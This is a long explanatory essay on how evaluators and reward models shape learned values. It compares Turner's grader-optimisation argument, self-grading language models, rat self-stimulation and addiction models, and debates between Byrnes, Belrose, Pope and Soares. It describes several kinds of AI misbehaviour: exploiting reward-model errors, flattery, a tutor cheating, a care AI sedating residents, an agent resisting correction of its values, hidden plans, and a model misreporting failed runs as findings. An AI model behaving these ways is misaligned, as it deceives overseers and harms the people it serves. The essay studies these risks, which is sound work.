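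The separation is incomplete even in Byrnes's model. If someone forms a plan that does harm without activating the thought "someone suffers", and the plan is rewarded, the brain will tend to repeat it. People also control their attention. A shopper who would hate to watch a chicken suffer can buy cheap chicken for years by not thinking about farms. Byrnes says the arrangement isn't very robust in humans and may not be a workable approach for AI at all.

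Commenters under the post suggested imitating the brain by letting such rewards update only the parts of a network responsible for desires. This would work only if language models have such parts or engineers can create them without making the model much less capable, and one commenter who proposed the idea questioned both.

### Turner's two children

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that much of this effort to build an evaluator that nobody can fool is misdirected. It would be better, he thinks, to build an agent that has no wish to fool one. His example is a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She can have one of two children:

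- Evaluation-child cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well.
- Value-child cares about working hard and behaving well.

At first both boys do their homework, and the mother can't tell them apart. But evaluation-child chooses plans by imagining how she would rate them, and he understands her ratings better as he gets smarter. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates plans that involve him slightly higher than they deserve, and evaluation-child starts spending more time near the gym. If he became superhumanly intelligent, he might discover that a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard would raise her rating from 9 to 10,000,000, and he would have every reason to draw it.

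Value-child could discover the same pattern, but he would have no use for it, because he wants to work hard and drawing scribbles isn't hard work. His values determine which plans he looks for, while evaluation-child looks for the plan with the highest rating.

This leads to Turner's claim that values don't have to give a sensible answer to every possible input. He describes a liking for sweets as thousands of small influences on decisions, such as a tendency to look for sweets when hungry. If a few of these disappeared, the person would still like sweets. Similarly, one student may care slightly more about grades and another about learning, and both will probably do well at school. An evaluator has much less room for error when a powerful search is looking for the plan it rates highest, because a single hugely overrated plan is enough to ruin the result.

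How much this matters depends on the number of plans an agent considers. Suppose one plan in 10,000 would fool the agent's evaluator and receive the top score. An agent that considers three plans has a 0.03% chance of finding one. With 10,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is above 99.99%. Turner says he usually considers about three plans. He also expects a reflective agent to avoid lines of thought that seem likely to trick it, because a plan that tricks it would not bring about what it wants.

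Several readers took Turner to be objecting to every system that contains an evaluator, and he revised his definition in December 2022. Under the new definition, an agent does "grader optimization" only if its main or only goal is to maximise the grader's output. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, but he isn't a grader optimiser. He would be one if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate most fun.

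Turner also said he was discussing how a trained agent makes decisions, not whether engineers should use a grader to train it, which limits what his argument implies about reward models. A policy trained with a bonus for flattery may come to value flattering people without valuing its score. It would then resemble value-child, but with a bad value. It would resemble evaluation-child only if training taught it to value the score itself. Overoptimisation can happen in either case.

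### The replies from Byrnes and Shah

Byrnes replied that Turner was really objecting to "simple static graders". Such a grader never updates, can't notice that a plan seems sketchy, and has to judge an enormous range of strange plans. The brain's evaluator has none of these limitations. It could consist of a billion learned patterns, each with its own score, and still work about as well if it lost a few. Turner's point about the liking for sweets therefore doesn't require an agent without a grader.

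Turner had doubted that making the grader smarter as the agent got smarter would help. Grading a plan is often easier than inventing one, but not when the agent knows how the grader works and is looking for plans that will mislead it. This objection to Byrnes's point about updating applies only to an agent that is trying to get a high grade, and in a person the planner mostly isn't working against the grader.

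Byrnes also pointed out that an agent with its own values can still do what its designer would see as exploiting an error. Turner's usual example is an AI that should make diamonds. If the AI's concept of a diamond differs from its programmer's, it may fill a warehouse with something the programmer considers worthless. As far as the AI can tell, it hasn't tricked anyone, and it may think it has found an excellent way to make diamonds. According to Byrnes, the conflict between programmer and AI is still there, but out of view.

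After talking to Byrnes, Turner attributed most of the disagreement to his own unclear writing. Byrnes later separated two ideas that he thought the original essay had conflated. The first is that everyone does what seems to them like a good idea, which is almost true by definition. The second is that only some people, such as committed hedonists, make that good feeling their goal. Turner replied that he couldn't find anything they disagreed on.

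He disagreed more deeply with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who asked how the mother is supposed to get value-child in the first place. She might instead get a boy who values difficult challenges, enrols in harder and harder courses, and fails them. Her information about what is good has to reach the child somehow, and errors can enter along the way. If she accidentally rewards the wrong thing, the child will pursue it with all his intelligence.

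Shah also applied this to Turner's point about small numbers of plans. An agent that considers only three plans probably doesn't generate them at random. If training has made the generator good at producing plans that score well, far more than one in 10,000 may exploit an error. If one in ten did, an agent that considered three plans would find at least one such plan 27% of the time.

Turner answered that Shah was treating values as if they had to be perfect. Shah replied that his worry was that a trainer might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward an AI for showing it, which would teach the AI to want pictures. He wasn't worried about a slightly incomplete liking for sweets. He also thought that an imperfect grader could work if it was good enough that the agent couldn't find its errors. Such a grader could read the agent's reasoning as well as its finished plan, and it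 could reject plans that made the agent much smarter unless the grader improved too.

Other readers doubted that limited search keeps people safe. One pointed out that people fall for scams and join cults even though they consider only a few plans at a time. Turner noted that in most of these cases someone else had designed the idea to win people over, but said the examples had made him think dangerous thoughts were more common than he had assumed.

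### A tutor that should teach fractions

Suppose engineers want an AI tutor that helps a pupil understand fractions, and training could produce any of three versions. The first aims for a high rating from the pupil's teacher. The second aims for the pupil to understand fractions. The third aims for the pupil to get worksheets right, because the engineers rewarded correct worksheets during training and never noticed that this differed from rewarding understanding.

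Each tutor now thinks of slipping the answers into its hints. The first will do it if it expects the teacher not to notice. The second won't, because the pupil would learn nothing, and it has no reason to look for ways around the teacher. Turner describes this difference, and it matters more as the tutors become more capable. But the third tutor will also slip in the answers, without thinking that it is cheating, and its pupil will be just as bad at fractions as the first tutor's.

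Whether the evaluator is internal makes no difference to the third tutor, because its judgement and its plans use the same mistaken concept of success. An update could help. If the teacher gives the pupil a surprise oral test and the result counts towards the tutor's reward, the tutor will start to get less reward for hints that contain the answers. The first tutor would also learn from the test, but mainly that this teacher gives oral tests.

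Turner could fairly reply that many errors are harmless, since a tutor that is a little too fond of pie charts will still teach fractions. His optimism depends on most training errors being like the pie charts, while Shah's doubts depend on enough of them being like the worksheets. Their exchange included no measurements of how common either kind of error is. It does show that engineers who prefer value-child still need a good evaluator during training to tell the second tutor from the third.

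### Language models that grade themselves

Some experiments test a simple form of sharing by having one language model both write and grade answers. In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta tried this with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They first trained it on a few thousand human-written answers and rankings from a public collection. In each later round, the model wrote several answers to each question and scored them out of five, and the researchers trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest.

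An automated judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's about 10% of the time before the self-graded rounds, about 15% after one round and about 20% after two. The model's agreement with human rankings also increased, from 79% to 82%, so the shared network became slightly better at judging as well as writing. However, its answers more than doubled in average length, and automated judges tend to favour long answers. Two rounds are also too few to show whether the gains would last.

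There is evidence that a shared network's errors can build up over longer runs. In the experiments that rewarded a model for giving its own most common answer, wrong answers that were already in the majority became more common until performance collapsed. The grader had all of the writer's concepts and was never out of date, but it had no information that the writer lacked. The policy that learned to raise its score by praising itself shows a different weakness, since a judge that reads a policy's text can also be swayed by the text's claims about itself.

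Language models also tend to prefer their own writing. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own summaries, the preference grew as the models got better at recognising them. This suggests that recognition contributes to the bias, though a model might also favour its own work because it writes in the style it rates highest.

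A model can also misjudge its own work because it doesn't detect its mistakes. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work and has people grade the results by the standard it expects of employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Through a misunderstanding, Astra gave the models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The same misunderstanding led it to report these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

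A month later, Kelly Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the employee standard. If such a model rated its own answers and trained on the highest-rated ones, it could be learning from work that Epoch's staff would not accept.

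## How co-adapting critics fail in people and animals

A language model that grades its own work may have no outside source of correction. A brain's critic learns throughout life from hunger, pain and other people's reactions, but it can still go badly wrong. Some of the clearest cases come from experiments that stimulate the brain's learning circuits directly, and from drugs that do something similar chemically.

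### Rats with a lever

In 1953, the psychologist James Olds watched a rat with an electrode in its brain explore an open enclosure. He used a hand-held button to deliver quarter-second pulses of current. According to a memoir of Olds published by the National Academy of Sciences (2024), the rat kept returning to wherever it had received the last pulse.

Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, then let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports that one rat pressed about 7,500 times over 12 hours of testing, averaging 742 presses an hour while the current was on. It almost stopped pressing when the current was off.

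Rats will sometimes press a lever without a reward. In a similar box with a pedal, they stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay beneath the only opening they could look out of, and about five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered current to the brain, they stepped on it 200 times or more in the first hour. Olds later saw rates as high as 5,000 an hour with electrodes in other parts of the brain.

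The rats' critics correctly learned to expect a strong signal from pressing the lever, but the signal no longer had anything to do with what the rats needed. Hunger doesn't always correct this, although it does for someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about meat. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they began to starve. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, which Olds and Milner had studied, still ate.

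A few people have had similar electrodes. In 1972, the psychiatrists Charles Moan and Robert Heath described a man who could stimulate his own septal area in three-hour sessions. He pressed the button up to 1,500 times in a session and protested when they disconnected it. They were trying to change his sexual orientation, in an experiment no ethics board would allow now. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose electrode was meant to relieve chronic pain. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. These are individual cases, so they show that compulsive self-stimulation can happen in people, but not how often.

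The pleasure of stimulation doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, notes that the stimulation people sought most was not always the most pleasant. He also describes experiments in which Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson watched rats' faces for signs of pleasure and disgust. Changing the rats' dopamine affected how hard they worked for a reward but not how much they seemed to enjoy it, while changing their opioid signals did affect how much they seemed to enjoy it. A critic can therefore learn to value something highly even if the experience is disappointing.

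### A prediction error that never reaches zero

Normally, a critic stops raising its estimate once it predicts the reward correctly, because the prediction error is then zero. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that addictive drugs remove this stopping point. Cocaine increases dopamine directly, whatever the brain expected. If dopamine carries the prediction error, the critic receives a positive error every time, as though the drug were always better than expected.

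In the notation used earlier for temporal-difference learning, his formula becomes

δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D).

D is the extra dopamine from the drug. The formula adds D to the ordinary error and then keeps the total from falling below D. Redish also discounts the reward r for delay, which makes no difference in the example below because γ is 1.

Suppose a drop of juice and a dose of a drug are each worth 1, nothing of value follows either, and the learning rate is 0.5. The drug also has a D of 0.2.

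| Times received | Error for juice | Learned value of juice | Error for drug | Learned value of drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.3 | 1.05 |

The two columns of values are fairly similar so far. On the fourth dose, however, the ordinary error is −0.05, because the critic's prediction now exceeds the reward from the drug. Adding D gives 0.15, which is below the minimum, so the error is 0.2 and the value rises by another 0.1, as it does with every later dose. After 100 doses the drug's value is 10.75, while the juice's value has settled at 1.

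The drug's value keeps growing only because the error can't fall below D, however far the reward falls short of the prediction. If the drug just added 0.2 to the error, its value would settle at 1.2, and it would act like a slightly larger reward. A critic with a flawed reward can still learn to predict that reward correctly, but this critic's prediction becomes less accurate with each dose.

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that the value grows without limit, because the brain adapts to repeated drug use. He also ran a version of the model in which each dose made dopamine 1% less effective. In the example, the steps of 0.1 would then shrink by 1% each time and add up to no more than 10, so the drug would still be greatly overvalued.

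In the model, a large enough alternative reward can still outweigh the drug, which fits experiments in which people choose cocaine less often when the alternative is more money. This may also explain why some treatment programmes have succeeded with vouchers for staying off drugs. But the model also predicts that price matters less as use continues. A price of 0.5 cancels half the value of a drug worth 1, but less than 5% of the value of one worth 10.75.

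### Tests of Redish's model

Redish's model predicts that blocking should fail when the reward is a drug. In blocking, a light that already predicts food keeps an animal from learning about a tone presented with it. A drug should always produce an error to learn from, so the animal should learn about the tone as well.

The first test went against the model. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues found normal blocking with a drug reward in 2007, according to Redish's 2021 chapter. In 2014, Jaffe and colleagues tested nicotine and looked at individual differences. Most of their rats showed normal blocking, but those that responded most strongly to nicotine showed it only with food. This is what the model predicts if it applies only to a minority of animals.

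Another experiment tested whether more of a drug always raises its value. In 2010, Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Redish's model predicts that the remaining lever should have become more valuable with every dose, however small, but the rats' behaviour did not fit this prediction. They seem to have learned that the lever now delivered less, which requires some kind of negative error. Redish suggests that his model may describe addicted animals but not the majority, which take drugs without losing control. This is reasonable given the nicotine result, but he proposed it after evidence had gone against the general version of the model, and only one of these experiments supports it directly.

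The model also predicts two surges of dopamine in an experienced user, one at the cue and one at the drug. Researchers have seen both in rats, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, which is in the ventral striatum. The model has only one error signal, so it doesn't explain why the surges occur in different places.

The most direct test came much later. Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025) recorded from individual dopamine neurons in male rats in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*. The rats learned that one tone meant sugar water, another meant an infusion of remifentanil, a very short-acting opioid, and a third meant nothing. On Redish's account, the neurons' response to the opioid tone should have grown much larger than their response to the sugar tone.

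In 21 neurons, the researchers found no significant difference between responses to the opioid cue and the sugar cue, although the rats were willing to work harder for the opioid than for the sugar water. The neurons of rats that had received opioids responded more strongly to the sugar tone, and even to the meaningless one, than those of rats that had not. The drug seems to have made the neurons more responsive in general, which is a problem for any theory that explains addiction by a runaway signal for drug cues alone. A defender of Redish could reply that remifentanil raised the neurons' activity slowly, over tens of seconds, while his model assumes a sharp surge, and that the experiment didn't single out the rats most prone to addiction.

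*Disordered gambling* points out that Redish's model seems to imply that only drugs can cause addiction, since a slot machine doesn't put anything into the bloodstream. In 2007, Redish and colleagues proposed a separate explanation for gambling, in which a win raises the value of the situation but a loss leads the gambler to decide that this was a different situation. Someone who wins on a Friday may learn that the machine pays, then lose on Monday and conclude that Mondays are unlucky. The value of playing on Fridays doesn't fall, because the gambler's critic uses accurate information about losses to revise the wrong estimate.

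A single runaway value also can't explain why the same rats seem to value cocaine both more and less than a drink sweetened with saccharin. If each dose requires twice as many lever presses as the one before, rats will keep pressing longer for cocaine than for saccharin. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory let such rats choose between two levers, most chose saccharin. Redish thinks rats use different decision systems in the two tests, one based on habit and one on planning.

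Something similar may explain why people keep taking drugs after they have decided to stop. *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) presents a model in which drugs gradually distort the values behind low-level habits, while the value a person consciously assigns to the drug stays low, so one evaluator in the brain can be wrong while another is still right. *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion* (Holton and Berridge, 2014) argues that people can't directly control their dopamine system but may still have some control over how it affects their actions.

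### How many users become dependent

Most people who try a drug don't become dependent on it. In 1994, James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler used a survey of about 8,000 Americans aged 15 to 54 to find out what share of each drug's users had already become dependent. In 2011, Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a later American survey to estimate what share would eventually become dependent.

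| Drug | Already dependent at some point (Anthony and colleagues) | Eventually dependent (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | No estimate |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

The tobacco figures differ so much partly because the second column covers a longer period. The later survey probably also left out people who had smoked only a few cigarettes. Both surveys may understate dependence on heroin and cocaine, because household surveys tend to miss people who are homeless, in prison or dead.

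These rates are high for something that can ruin a life, but they would be higher if one exposure captured every critic. The people who tried heroin weren't a random sample, so the rate for everyone else could be higher or lower. Dependence isn't always permanent. Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had become addicted to narcotics in Vietnam and found that only about one in eight became addicted again, even briefly, within three years of coming home. Most had left behind the cheap supply and the places and people they associated with the drug.

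### Refusing to try the exploit

The table leaves out people who never try these drugs, and most people never try heroin. Their avoidance is puzzling if people are simply trying to maximise reward, since many have heard that heroin feels extraordinarily good. Byrnes explains in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that people choose using the critic's current estimate, and the critic of someone who has never tried heroin has never received its reward.

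Suppose someone offers Daniel heroin at a party. He thinks of needles, of a cousin who stole from her parents, and of missing his daughter's birthday, and his critic assigns taking it a value of −3. If he took it, the immediate reward might be 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, his critic's estimate would rise from −3 to 3.5, and he might want it again. But that update happens only if he takes the drug, so his decision tonight depends on the current estimate of −3.

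Daniel could be refusing the drug because he expects withdrawal and poverty, which would be a sensible prediction of his future rewards, or because he wants to remain someone who cares about his daughter. To separate these reasons, suppose the drug came with a free lifetime supply and no withdrawal, but made him indifferent to her. If he still refused, he would be protecting his present values even though this meant giving up future reward. Brian Tomasik (2014) suggested something similar about AI: a system clever enough to fake its own reward signal may also see that doing so would defeat its current goals. He called the argument speculative.

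In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls this kind of refusal "deliberate incomplete exploration" and offers his own example: he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. Some people go further and change the reward. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the opioids' effect. In these cases, people act on their present values to avoid or alter a reward that would otherwise change those values.

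The strategy works only if the person recognises the trap in advance. Daniel knows about heroin because he has seen or heard what happened to other people who took it. The first patients to receive a new painkiller have no such warning, and neither do rats with a lever. An AI that discovers a flaw in its reward before anybody else would have no warning either. Many habits also don't look like traps until they have formed. Redish's example is a teenager who takes up smoking because he wrongly thinks it will make him attractive. His critic also evaluates the choice before the update, but it relies on a false belief.

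It is also unclear how much people avoid heroin in order to protect their values. Heroin is illegal, expensive and hard for most people to find, and their friends would disapprove. Any of these could keep someone away from it even if they never considered how it might change them.

The argument also doesn't apply easily to ordinary RLHF. Daniel can leave the party, but a policy in training doesn't choose which of its sampled answers are used to update it. If it writes an answer that exploits the reward model, the high score makes similar answers more likely, regardless of any preference the policy might have about the change. To avoid exploits as Daniel does, a system would need to understand its training and control what it tries.

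An agent that avoids experiences that would change its values might not be reassuring, because the avoidance protects bad values as well as good ones. Byrnes asks readers to imagine being the programmer who wrote the reward function, while the agent avoids experiences that would bring its desires into line with that function. This is welcome if the reward is flawed and the agent's values are good, but if the agent has learned something harmful that the reward would have corrected, avoidance prevents the correction. Avoidance also makes it harder to predict what the agent will end up wanting.

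People don't always protect their values, either. Byrnes imagines a man leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament who turns down a meditation workshop that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. Yet many people are glad their desires changed as they got older, and see the change as wisdom. Byrnes therefore considers resistance to changes in values a very strong tendency, but not an inevitable one.

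### Byrnes's dilemma

If a critic can learn the flaws in its reward, one might try to stop it from learning at the right moment, but Byrnes thinks this causes other problems. An AI has to keep learning about the world to be useful, but it might be possible to stop updating its desires. Byrnes also calls these desires visceral reactions, meaning immediate feelings that something is good or bad.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) calls the choice of whether to keep updating a learner's desires the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". If the desires keep updating, they come to fit the reward source even where it is wrong, which is called over-sculpting. If they stop, the problem is under-sculpting: they stay attached to concepts that keep changing as the learner finds out more, and eventually the old lessons no longer mean what they did.

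A girl called Ruth, for example, might learn to feel ashamed of lying because her parents get angry whenever they catch her. Later she becomes an estate agent. If her feelings keep updating from other people's reactions, buyers may never complain about flattering descriptions they can't check, and her boss may be delighted with the sales. Her shame then fades until she feels it only about lies that somebody would notice.

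If her feelings had stopped updating when she was twelve, she would still hate saying anything false. But much of the deception in her job doesn't involve false statements. A wide-angle lens makes a bedroom look larger, and a listing leaves out the damp. Nothing she learned as a child would make her uneasy about either. She might also feel guilty about hiding a surprise party from a friend, because the old lesson applies to a case her parents never had in mind.

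An AI could have the same problem. Suppose an AI looks after the residents of a care home, and its reward is how comfortable they say they are. When a new sedative becomes available, sedated residents report no discomfort, so the AI gets a high reward whenever it uses the drug. If its desires keep updating, it comes to value sedation and gives the drug to people who would rather be awake.

Now suppose engineers stop the updates before the sedative arrives. The AI's desire for residents to be comfortable keeps a weight of +1. At first, its concept of comfort includes conversation and interest in the day as well as freedom from pain, so the thought of a heavily sedated resident would activate the concept at only 0.3. But the AI goes on learning medicine and comes to think of comfort mainly as the absence of distress in the nervous system. The same thought now activates the concept at 0.9, so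 the desire adds three times as much to the plan's score, although its weight hasn't changed. The AI may end up sedating people for this reason instead.

The second failure is easy to underestimate. When people judge whether a strange new situation counts as comfort or flourishing, they consult their own feelings as well as the definition. An AI without those feelings would have only the pattern it had learned. A commenter under *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* thought this too pessimistic, because models such as Claude can already use moral intuitions from their training to reason about fairly unfamiliar cases. Byrnes partly anticipates this objection in his essay, where he notes that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so cases that seem strange may not be new to a language model. Neither the commenter nor Byrnes offers a test of how such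 a model handles cases that are new to it.

Phobias are a more familiar example of a feeling that has stopped updating. In Byrnes's account, the thought of a spider can set off the alarm it predicts, so seeing thousands of harmless garden spiders may not change the feeling. The person may need carefully designed exposure therapy to break the loop.

Byrnes used to associate pausing these updates with kindness, partly because of his theory that compassion survives because it isn't updated when other people are absent. In 2026 he wrote that he had overstated the connection. On its own, pausing updates produces things like phobias and risk aversion. Compassion also requires a reward that responds to the right thing, such as the belief that someone else is happy.

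Stopping early also depends on the good lesson coming first. Byrnes doubts this for honesty, because people react immediately to how honest someone appears. A learner could pick up "seem honest" before "be honest", and stopping early would then preserve the wrong lesson. He thinks any useful pause would have to block some updates in some situations while allowing others.

He tentatively concludes that, where a choice is necessary, AI developers must mostly accept continued updating and its risk. His main reason is that people already live this way. Their feelings about right and wrong keep changing with experience, and the world has had to cope with the results. Stopping the updates would also remove the contact with other people that may keep values sane. In an imagined debate in the same essay, his pessimistic side notes that people tend to start behaving in strange or harmful ways when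 they are isolated or have unchecked power. His optimistic side replies that Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's long-serving leader, held great power for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble.

Byrnes has two suggestions for reducing the risk. A capable AI could use foresight to protect the values it already cares about, as Daniel does at the party. Developers could also have the AI tell people what it has worked out instead of acting on it alone, so that the world changes more slowly while the problem remains unsolved. But he admits that this only delays the problem, because an AI could drastically change its concepts just by thinking hard about philosophy.

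## Whether the comparison supports optimism about AI

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope see human childhood as encouraging evidence about AI. Their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" puts the risk that AI will cause human extinction at about 1%. In a passage quoted in Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they argue that parents can't see or adjust the connections in a child's brain, so they rely on setting an example and on rewards and punishments. Most children still absorb their culture's values and become reasonably sociable. They think AI developers should be able to do better, because developers can read and change every number in a network.

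Combined with other things Belrose wrote that year, the argument is roughly:

1. Simple innate rewards reliably produce people with broadly decent values.
2. Developers are in the position of the innate reward system, but with much finer control.
3. Developers should therefore be able to give AI systems decent values.

To support the claim about innate rewards, Belrose imagines an anthropologist studying humans 100,000 years ago. The anthropologist would have noticed empathy, care for children and a desire for revenge, and might have predicted that they would last. All three have lasted, even though the rewards behind them must be simple enough to fit in the genome and are easy to trick. The human genome's roughly 3 billion letters take up less than a gigabyte, while the 6 billion parameters of InstructGPT's reward model take up about 12 gigabytes at two bytes each. Belrose suggests that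 developers may already have an advantage over nature.

A larger reward function can hold more detail, but some of that detail may be wrong. The anthropologist's list also includes revenge, so even reliable innate rewards can produce behavior that isn't decent.

Even if the whole argument is right, it shows only that developers could build AI with good values. Byrnes would still expect trouble, because somebody may deliberately build an AI that wants something intensely, whether for profit, for fame or just to see what happens.

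### Drives, upbringing and decency

Byrnes thinks the essay mixes up two explanations of why people turn out well. Children might have innate drives to be kind, fit in and copy people they admire, or parents and society might shape them through rewards and punishments. He leans towards the first explanation. He finds crediting parents almost as odd as thanking them for their children's four-chambered hearts, although he accepts that isolation, malnutrition or lead poisoning can severely harm a child.

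If upbringing is the main reason people are decent, freezing the reward model is a serious problem, because standard training would lack the ongoing correction that keeps them decent. A boy who learns to charm his grandmother instead of helping her will meet teachers and friends who are harder to charm, and his critic will learn from them. A policy that learns to exploit flaws in a frozen reward model gets no such correction until engineers collect new judgements.

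If human values come mostly from innate drives, which change little, then an evaluator can stay fixed and still produce good values. But the result then depends heavily on what the evaluator rewards, and a reward model learns something quite different from a drive. Byrnes gives the example of laughter, where the innate drive probably depends on hormones and signals in the hypothalamus, while a reward model learns something closer to an adult's sense of humour. Adult preferences may still be good to train on, but Byrnes thinks optimists should argue for that directly, without appealing to innate drives.

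People who lack the usual social drives provide some evidence. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes imagines somebody watching a man queue for ice cream. Without social drives, the observer learns only that queuing leads to ice cream and that nobody minds. Most people also feel a slight pull to do what the man does, particularly if they admire him. The pull doesn't come from understanding other people, since hunters and soldiers can understand well what their targets want. Byrnes cites Jon Ronson's *The Psychopath Test*, in which talking about empathy mainly taught one man to fake it.

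People who lack social drives presumably have critics that learn throughout life, and others correct them often. Correction can change their behaviour. According to Byrnes, appealing to a violent person's interest in staying out of prison sometimes works. But it doesn't seem to make them care about others. This suggests that a critic that keeps learning isn't enough without the right drives, although these people may also learn differently.

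The drives may not be enough either. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that many people are selfish when they can get away with it, so other people's reactions probably matter too. On this view, a frozen reward model lacks some of the correction that people get, and it also lacks some of the drives unless adult preferences are a good substitute for them.

Byrnes says that over 95% of people have innate social drives. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he discusses one he calls Approval Reward. He also lists intuitions people take from human life, for example that kindness is natural and that social norms mostly enforce themselves. If these intuitions come from an innate drive, they may be poor guides to an AI that lacks it.

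Nobody knows exactly how these drives work, but an optimist could argue that they are at least simple. One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that simple drives should be relatively easy to reproduce for developers who can experiment on an AI and look inside it. Another, crediting Turner, argued that if one simple function of sensory input can lead to human values, many others probably can too. This is possible, but a few hundred lines of code can specify an enormous number of different drives. Developers would also need to recognise the right one, and some failures might only show up once an AI had the power to do serious harm.

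### What it means to be the reward system

Byrnes wrote that he wasn't sure what "we are the innate reward system" meant, even for language models. Belrose replied that it just means developers directly update an AI's neural circuitry with "white box optimizers", which are algorithms with access to the inside of a network. The main example is gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the result and then adjusts all the weights. The brain's reward system also changes connections from the inside, though more crudely, while a parent can only influence the connections in a child's brain from outside. Belrose thinks the point would apply to brain-like AI as well.

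Understood this way, the claim is about how feedback changes a network, and it could be true whether or not the reward model is frozen. But direct access to the network doesn't make the feedback correct. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning makes this update after each answer:

change in weights = learning rate × advantage × gradient of log(probability of the answer).

The gradient has a value for every weight, and there are often billions of weights. The evaluator affects the gradient only through the advantage, which in this version is a single number for the whole answer. Suppose a flattering review of a business plan should have an advantage of −0.4, but an error in the reward model makes it +0.2. Gradient descent will then adjust the weights to make such reviews more likely. Finer control over the weights makes the policy better at learning the reward model's mistakes as well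 as its correct judgements.

Belrose also argued that gradient descent is almost impossible to trick because it acts on everything the network computes. If an AI were secretly planning to kill people, training would tend to repurpose the circuitry behind the plan to improve performance. Byrnes objected that people can keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. He guessed that the brain's temporal-difference learning is cruder than gradient descent. Belrose asked why anyone would expect the human reward system to erase every secret desire.

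A reward model scores only the finished text, so it can't penalise a secret plan that never affects the text. The plan might still disappear if its circuitry is reused for something else, but it's unclear how strong the pressure to reuse it is in a large network. Retraining the reward model on new judgements wouldn't help if the people making them also saw only the text.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers are in the position of natural selection instead. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of beavers, which plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that engineers have made silent. Selection favoured working dams, but the beavers ended up with a response to a sound. Yudkowsky and Soares think chatbots may have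 acquired a drive to flatter in a similar way, because training often rewarded flattery.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that evolution is a bad comparison because the animals of each generation go through billions of steps of learning, all of which is lost when they die. Selection only slightly changes which traits the next generation inherits. AI training, by contrast, directly changes the network that does the learning, and developers can choose its data and reward individual answers.

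Developers act like an innate reward system during a training run but more like natural selection when they revise the reward between runs, so each comparison fits part of what they do. Pope is right that developers have far more control than natural selection does. But in either case, a learner can pick up the wrong drive if two things occurred together during training, as longer answers and better answers often do.

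### What developers can do that parents can't

Optimists can accept that a frozen reward model becomes outdated but point out that engineers can retrain it, which reduces overoptimisation in experiments. However, an AI that keeps learning may be harder to test. Byrnes objected in his essay that once such an AI has read the morning newspaper, it differs slightly from the system that developers tested.

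Belrose replied that developers could include the learning in their tests by letting the AI learn for a while in different environments. Continual learning tends to be less stable, but Belrose pointed out that the instability harms an AI's abilities as well as its values. In Belrose's view, a pessimist would need to explain why the harm to its values would be much worse and why tests would miss it. Tests might miss it because the AI could later find an opportunity that they didn't include.

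"AI is easy to control" also suggests that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next. Better assistants could keep the evaluator as capable as the policy. A commenter under Byrnes's essay replied that this works if each generation shares its developers' goals, but may fail if developers have only gotten useful work from AIs while preventing them from causing a catastrophe. Those AIs could all turn against people once their work becomes too hard for a human to check.

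Another reply is that language models start with human concepts. Natural selection couldn't give early animals a desire to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes to attach it to. Pretraining exposes a language model to many stories and arguments about kindness before reinforcement learning begins. Pope argues that human values are easy for a network to learn and to use in making decisions. He therefore expects developers to get an AI with good values before they get one that could destroy civilisation by itself.

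Soares's *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) objects that it is easy to get an AI to understand what people want but hard to get it to care. Pope replied in the comments that Soares had misread the essay, and that its claim was about which concepts an AI would base its decisions on, not just which it would understand.

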